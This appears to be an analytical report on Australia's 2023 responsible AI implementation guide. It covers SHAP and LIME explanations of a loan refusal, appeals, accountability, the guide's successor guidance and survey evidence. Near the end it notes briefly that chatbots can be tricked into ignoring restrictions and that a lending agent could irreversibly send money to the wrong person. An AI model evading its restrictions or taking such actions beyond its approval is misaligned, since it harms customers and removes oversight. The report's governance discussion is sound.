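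A global explanation describes how a model generally works, for example that it gives a lot of weight to unpaid debts. The nurse needs a local explanation, which describes one decision. SHAP and LIME, two popular methods in the guide, can both provide local explanations.

SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the facts that went into it. Suppose the lender approves scores of 50 or more, and only two facts distinguish the nurse from an average applicant. When SHAP leaves a fact out, it typically averages the prediction over the values other applicants have for that fact.

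| Facts included | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 60 |
| Four months in her job | 54 |
| Unpaid bill | 50 |
| Both | 40 |

The score falls by 10 points if SHAP adds the bill first and by 14 if it adds the bill second. SHAP averages the two and attributes a loss of 12 points to the bill. The same calculation attributes a loss of 8 points to her time in the job, and together the two account for the full drop of 20. With more facts, SHAP averages over every possible order, or estimates that average.

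LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the nurse's record and runs them through the model. It then fits a simple model to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The simple model's weights are the explanation. They hold only for cases near hers, and they can change if the developers define "near" differently.

The guide cautions that explanations based on feature importance, such as SHAP's, are "commonly misleading". One reason is that related facts can substitute for each other. If a lender records both salary and monthly deposits, and the two always match, a model that uses only salary can make the same predictions for every customer as one that gives half the weight to each. Yet a common version of SHAP assigns all the importance to salary in the first model and only half in the second. A developer who removes an "important" fact may find that its importance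 moves to a related one.

Another reason is that acting on an important fact may not bring the expected result. Reid and colleagues give the example of advising someone to take a better-paid job, which raises their salary but resets their time with an employer. The nurse has a similar problem. The SHAP result may describe the model correctly, but it cannot show that the unpaid bill isn't hers.

In December 2023 the World Privacy Forum questioned how governments were recommending methods for measuring AI systems. Its report *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) found that 7 of the 18 AI governance tools it examined used or named methods it considered unsuitable, and warned that poor tools could create false confidence. The count includes tools that only mention a method, which is a much smaller fault than building a test on it. The Australian guide names SHAP and LIME, as well as the fairness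 toolkits AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas. It does include a caution on the page after it introduces SHAP and LIME, but a reader looking only for the name of a tool could miss it.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that most explanation software is for developers and that objective measures of a good explanation are lacking. They suggest testing whether people who have read an explanation can predict what the model will do. For loans, an interpretable model may be the safer choice if it is only slightly less accurate, because the lender can explain the actual calculation.

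### Challenging a decision

The guide lets the owner decide, with help from lawyers and specialists, which decisions are significant enough to need an appeal process. It refers to a European right to contest decisions that significantly affect a person, but that right is narrower than the guide suggests. Rountree and colleagues note that it covers decisions based solely on automated processing. But European judges have read this condition broadly. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a credit rating agency, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision, even though a bank made the final choice about the loan.

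If the nurse objects, a person should review her case. Reid and colleagues want a responsible human to make the final decision, because people can bring context and compassion that a system may lack. They suggest building on existing complaints processes and deciding in advance who handles each step. They set no deadlines, although the Principle asks for a timely process. They also do not discuss the risk that reviewers will defer to the score. A lender could reduce that risk by having reviewers examine the file before they see the score.

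The nurse can help the reviewer most by finding the mistaken bill. The OAIC guidelines explain that she has a legal right to request access to her personal information and ask for its correction. If the lender breaches privacy law, she can complain in writing to the lender, then to an outside dispute scheme the lender belongs to, and then to the regulator. This process works for wrong or mishandled data, but not for a harsh decision based on accurate data.

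The guide distinguishes recourse from redress. Recourse is a person's ability to get a decision changed through a review. If the reviewer removes the bill and the nurse's score rises to 56, the lender can approve her loan. Redress means repairing the harm that the decision caused. If she has already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, the lender might pay her the difference. The guide does not say how to value such harm or when to offer compensation. Its chapter on explanation also uses "recourse" in a different sense, to mean advice on what a person could change to get a better result. The guide calls giving such advice an open problem.

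It is often better to let people object before a decision takes effect, and Reid and colleagues recommend this where they expect frequent errors. The lender could show the nurse a provisional refusal and the records behind it, and she would probably see at once that the bill was not hers.

Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates the value and limits of letting people challenge automated decisions early. The government compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with averages from annual tax data, and automatically raised debts against them. HSF Kramer explains that the calculation did not allow for irregular work and that the rules behind the scheme were unlawful. The government agreed to pay $2.4 billion, including $1.76 billion in forgiven debts. An earlier chance to object might have exposed individual errors, but correcting them one by one would have left the faulty rule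 in place. An organisation therefore needs to look for patterns in successful challenges and give someone the authority to stop the system.

### Who answers to whom

Reid and colleagues define accountability as a relation with three basic parts: an accountable party, a clear scope of responsibility, and a forum to which the party must answer. The forum can demand reasons, which the party must be able to give. It may also have the power to impose penalties or corrections.

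This definition is useful for finding where accountability is missing. The lender's system owner may have to justify the cut-off score to a governance committee, and the lender must answer to the privacy regulator for its privacy policy. But the new federal rules only require the lender to describe its automated decisions in general, so the nurse cannot use them to demand an explanation of why she was refused.

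The guide makes an organisation's board ultimately accountable for its AI systems. Developers have to explain what is lost when they turn the owner's objectives into mathematics, and a governance committee checks the result against the organisation's values. Reid and colleagues also recommend training suited to each role and a register of each important design choice, who made it and why. A business with five employees may have no committee, and its manager may be both the person held accountable and the one holding them to account. The guide warns that other frameworks may assume ethics boards that small firms lack, but its own division of roles has much the same weakness.

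An outside audit can provide some of the missing independence. The auditor establishes the system's purpose, examines the data, tests how the system turns data into decisions, and recommends improvements. The guide cites bodies that recommend such audits, including the European Union and the Australian Human Rights Commission. It doesn't explain how to choose a qualified auditor or how to protect the auditor's independence from the business paying for the audit. It also doesn't require the business to publish the report, so customers may never learn what the auditor found.

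Reid and colleagues suggest counting ethical objectives in staff performance reviews and making the same owner responsible for both business and ethical goals. The owner then can't leave fairness to a colleague, but this does little if the owner's bonus depends only on the number of loans. Rewarding a single fairness score may lead staff to improve the score without treating applicants any better. Directors could instead reward work that is harder to fake, such as finding a fault early or correcting the cause of repeated successful appeals.

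## How the guide was used and what has replaced it

Reid and colleagues wrote the guide for businesses, but most of its documented uses are in government. In 2024 the federal, state and territory governments published a joint framework for checking that their own AI systems are safe and responsible. The Department of Finance lists the guide as one of six publications that informed the framework's practices, which also draw on what the governments were already doing.

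### Traces of the guide in government

The wording under the framework's headings is better evidence that it drew on the guide than the headings themselves, because both documents follow the eight Principles. For example, the guide recommends pilots to "discover problems, iterate and scale", and the framework recommends them to "identify and mitigate problems and iterate and scale the solution". The guide calls for "accurate, representative data" to train and validate models, and the framework calls for "accurate, representative, authenticated and reliable datasets".

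The framework also tells governments to be ready to switch a system off quickly if they find a problem they cannot resolve. None of the guide's 26 practices covers this. Reid and colleagues mention withdrawing a system only briefly, as a response to unfairness, and note that withdrawal may itself do harm if the system performs an essential role.

The Digital Transformation Agency, which issues AI guidance to federal agencies, borrowed more closely. Its *Transparency and explainability* refers officials to the guide for more on documentation and explanations, and recommends the same three documents in the same order: a fact sheet about the system, a sheet about its data, and a register of design decisions. The definitions of explainability are also nearly the same. Both texts describe conveying a system's decision process to people "even if they don't fully understand" its inner workings.

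The Agency introduced errors into some of the technical advice it took from the guide. It lists partial dependence plots and random forest permutation analysis as local explanations, but both are normally global methods. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average prediction changes with one input, and permutation analysis measures how much worse the model performs overall when that input's values are shuffled. An official who relied on the list might tell someone refused a benefit how the system treats applicants on average, which doesn't explain the refusal. The Agency's page also omits the guide's warning that explanations based on feature importance are commonly misleading.

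A second Digital Transformation Agency page, *Human-centred values*, refers officials to the guide for templates and methods on diversity. These references show that the Agency considered the guide worth reading, but not that officials read it or changed a system because of it. The guide's listing in CSIRO's *Responsible AI Network resources archive*, which was aimed at businesses, likewise doesn't show that businesses read it or acted on it.

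### From ten guardrails to six practices

In September 2024 the government published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard as a new starting point for businesses. Its ten guardrails covered governance, risk management, data, testing, human oversight, transparency, contestability, supply chains, compliance and engagement with the people a system affects. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard*, the first version concentrated on organisations that use AI, because they were the majority and had the greatest need for guidance. That version included advice on procurement, which had troubled businesses since they first tested the Principles.

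Nine of the Standard's ten voluntary guardrails closely matched the mandatory ones the government was considering for high-risk uses of AI. A lender that adopted the voluntary guardrails early could expect to make fewer changes if the mandatory ones became law.

The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption*, published on 21 October 2025, replaced the ten guardrails with six practices. Organisations with more AI experience had found the Standard useful for checking their procedures, but most of industry wanted something shorter and more practical, especially for small and medium firms. The Centre therefore produced two versions. The shorter one, *Foundations*, lists 30 actions for organisations in the early stages of adopting AI and marks 13 of them as places to start. The longer one, *Implementation guidance*, is for governance professionals and technical experts, and also covers companies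 that develop AI.

Gradient Institute developed *Foundations* and its templates with the National AI Centre, according to the Centre's *Acknowledgements*, which also credit the Institute, Data61 and the Human Technology Institute with helping to create the guidance. Gradient Institute estimates in its *Impact Report 2025* that it has shaped 80 per cent of the government's AI guides for industry. Because much of the advice comes from the same people, any similarity between the 2023 guide and the new guidance is weak evidence that the guide's practices work.

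### What changed

*Implementation guidance* includes a table that matches the old guardrails to the new practices, although several rows refer to clauses that do not exist, such as 2.4.2 and 3.5.2. The table does not cover the 2023 guide. The comparison below is unofficial, and some of its matches are approximate.

| New practice | Closest practices in the 2023 guide |
| --- | --- |
| Decide who is accountable | Raise awareness of responsible AI; establish roles and responsibilities |
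| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Elicit potential impacts; assess impacts; incorporate diversity; contextualise fairness; understand contestability obligations; establish human review of contested decisions; support impacted individuals |
| Measure and manage risks | Set ethical objectives; mitigate unfair impacts |
| Share essential information | Make appropriate disclosures; enable external scrutiny; offer appropriate explanations |
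| Test and monitor | Measure fairness; consult privacy and security experts; guard against attacks; collect as little personal information as possible; curate datasets; conduct pilot studies; monitor and evaluate continuously; conduct independent external audits |
| Maintain human control | No close match |
| No clear place in the new guidance | Design for human autonomy; achieve outcomes ethically; consider models designed to preserve privacy; create positive incentives |

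On this count, 22 of the 26 practices survive in some form. The Centre also kept two of the guide's more useful ideas. The first is that organisations should assess each use of a system separately, since using ChatGPT to draft marketing emails carries different risks from using it to assess job applications. The second is that they should consider the consequences of not deploying a system as well as the risks of deploying it.

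Contestability no longer has its own heading, as it did in the Principles and the guardrails, but most of its content remains. *Foundations* includes channels for challenging AI decisions among the first steps and asks organisations to make sure they can put things right. The longer version also calls for monitoring these challenges for signs of a systemic fault, which the guide did not. Neither version sets a deadline for answering a complaint.

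The main additions concern running and stopping a system. Organisations should keep a register of all their AI, including AI embedded in other software. The guide mentions registers mostly as a form of public disclosure. Organisations should also investigate incidents, build in points where people can pause or shut down a system, and keep another way of doing critical work if it fails. *Foundations* recommends that buyers ask the supplier for proof of proper testing.

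The Centre has replaced the long lists of software with a policy template, a register template and a tool for screening risky uses. A small business will probably find these easier to use than a catalogue of programming libraries. A development team loses more, particularly on fairness, because *Implementation guidance* tells organisations to document the risk of unwanted bias but does not explain how to choose a fairness measure or reduce a gap between groups. The 2023 guide is still more useful for those tasks.

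### The status of the Principles

On 2 December 2025 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated its page on the Principles. The page now uses the past tense, saying they "guided" businesses and governments, and a notice at the top says the new guidance "evolves" them. The page still read this way in July 2026.

"Evolves" could mean that the guidance replaces the Principles or builds on them. Lee Hickin, the Centre's executive director, leaned towards the second meaning in a video accompanying the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), saying the six practices "maintain alignment" with the Principles. Governments still rely on the Principles. The joint framework follows all eight, and the Digital Transformation Agency has officials assess AI systems under headings such as human-centred values and accountability.

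The Principles were always voluntary, so the change of tense doesn't affect anyone's legal duties. A business starting now can reasonably begin with *Foundations*. A company that sells AI to government still needs to know the eight Principles.

### What the Responsible AI Index can show

The Responsible AI Index is a recurring survey of how far Australian organisations have adopted responsible AI practices. The research firm Fifth Quadrant developed it with the entrepreneur Catriona Wallace, and Gradient Institute helped with the early editions. The institute's *The Responsible AI Index report has launched* describes a first edition covering more than 400 organisations, of which 8 per cent were "mature".

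At the guide's launch, CSIRO quoted a gap between belief and practice of 82 per cent against less than 24 per cent. Those figures also came from research by Fifth Quadrant and the Institute, according to Bushell-Embling's *CSIRO publishes report on ethical use of AI* (2023). The Institute therefore helped to produce both the guide and the main evidence that businesses needed one. An independent survey would have been more persuasive, though this doesn't make the figures wrong. In October 2025 the National AI Centre put the gap at 78 per cent against 29 per cent.

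Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) and *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) report results from two comparable surveys. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* adds later results from organisations that assessed themselves with an online version of the Index.

| | 2024 survey | 2025 survey | Later self-assessments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
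| Sample | 413 | 418 | Nearly 250 |
| Average score out of 100 | 44 | 43 | 44 |
| "Emerging" (below 25) | 16% | 17% | 31% |
| "Leading" (70 or more) | 8% | 12% | 21% |

The share of leading organisations rose by 4 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, but the margin of error on that change is also about 4 points, even if we treat the online panel as a random sample. Fifth Quadrant takes the similar averages in the last two columns as a sign that 44 is a fair national figure. But the self-assessed group had far more organisations at both extremes, and the averages may agree partly by chance.

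The scoring is also generous. In 2025 an organisation received two points for each of 45 practices it had implemented and one point for each it only planned to implement. An organisation that planned all 45 practices but had implemented none would score 50 out of 100, which is above the national average and enough for Fifth Quadrant to class it as "implementing".

The average score can stay flat even when individual organisations improve. In the 2025 survey, organisations that had used AI for at least four years scored 54 on average, and newer users scored 42. If the share of newer users rises by 10 percentage points, the overall average falls by 1.2 points without any organisation getting worse. That share rose between 2024 and 2025, so newcomers may account for the whole fall in the average from 44 to 43.

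None of this can show whether the guide helped. Fifth Quadrant changed the Index in 2024 and tracks scores only from then, so there is no comparable score from before the guide came out in June 2023. In 2025 it changed the list of practices again, to match the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The answers are self-reported, and the survey has no comparison group of similar organisations that did not use the guide. It also leaves out organisations with fewer than 20 employees, including many of the small businesses the guide was meant for. In September 2026, Fifth Quadrant's *The Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) was still the latest edition on the firm's website.

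### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

The later self-assessments lend some support to the view that voluntary guidance is too weak. Fifth Quadrant found that 53 per cent of these organisations had engaged their leaders on responsible AI and 45 per cent had a risk or governance committee. Only 21 per cent gave members of the public a way to seek recourse if a system harmed them, and 20 per cent had robust processes for detecting drift and unintended consequences after launch.

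A likely reason is that a committee is cheap and makes a business look responsible, while an appeal process costs money every time someone uses it and mostly benefits people outside the business. Voluntary guidance gives a business little reason to accept that cost. The true figures may be lower still, because organisations that volunteer for a self-assessment probably care more about the subject than most.

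The government relies partly on existing laws. The National AI Centre lists directors' duties and privacy, consumer, negligence and anti-discrimination law among those that may apply to AI. These laws bind a business whether or not it has adopted any of the six practices. When the Department of Industry, Science and Resources introduced the 2024 Standard, it wanted low-risk uses of AI to flourish "largely unimpeded".

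The National AI Plan of December 2025 continues in this direction. It commits to "responsible innovation", to legal and ethical frameworks that protect rights, and to an AI Safety Institute, according to the consultancy EY, which considers the Plan more a letter of intent than a comprehensive strategy. The government has also launched a website to help smaller organisations find guidance and tools (Digital Watch, *Australia launches national AI platform 'AI.gov.au'*).

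The government's case is convincing for software that reorders stock, where a mistake costs little and the business bears most of the loss. It is weaker for lending or hiring, because general laws often depend on the injured person noticing the harm and proving it. A job applicant who never learns that software ranked her last can do neither. Requiring disclosure and human review for such decisions would address this problem without adding requirements for low-risk uses.

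### How well the guide has aged

Reid and colleagues expected newer tools to replace the ones they listed, many of the practices to stay relevant, and new practices to emerge. The October 2025 guidance fits this forecast, since the Centre kept most of the practices and dropped the lists of software. But dropping the lists is weak evidence that the tools had become obsolete, because the Centre was trying to shorten its advice.

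The guide's references to law and standards are more clearly out of date. It describes the European Union's AI Act as a draft, and it came out before the ISO standard on impact assessment. Its practices are still usable, but its statements about legal duties need checking.

Reid and colleagues warned that generative AI chatbots invent facts and references, and that users can trick them into ignoring their restrictions. They said people should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and noted that watermarks for generated content were an emerging technology that users might defeat. This advice is still useful, but it mostly concerns systems that produce text or images for a person to read and judge.

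An AI agent takes actions to achieve a goal, often by using other software. In the 2025 Index, 38 per cent of organisations in the largest group, "developing", already used agents. Suppose a lender's agent collects documents, emails applicants, updates their records and pays out approved loans. The guide's advice on pilots, monitoring and clear responsibilities still applies, but the lender also has to decide which accounts the agent can reach, which actions need a person's approval, and how to stop it halfway through a task. The appeals process that can correct a wrong refusal may not recover money the agent has sent to the wrong person.

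The new guidance covers some of this. *Foundations* calls for risk management that takes account of agents, human oversight that matches a system's autonomy, and points where people can pause a system or reverse what it has done. The longer version mentions controls on access to tools and other systems, but addresses them to developers. Businesses that deploy agents need that advice at least as much, because they are often the ones connecting them to email accounts or payment systems. Among the organisations in Fifth Quadrant's later self-assessments, only 17 per cent had oversight measures suited to self-learning or autonomous systems. Gradient Institute's announcement of the guidance, *New Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), pictures a separate report it had already produced on analysing the risks of several agents working together.
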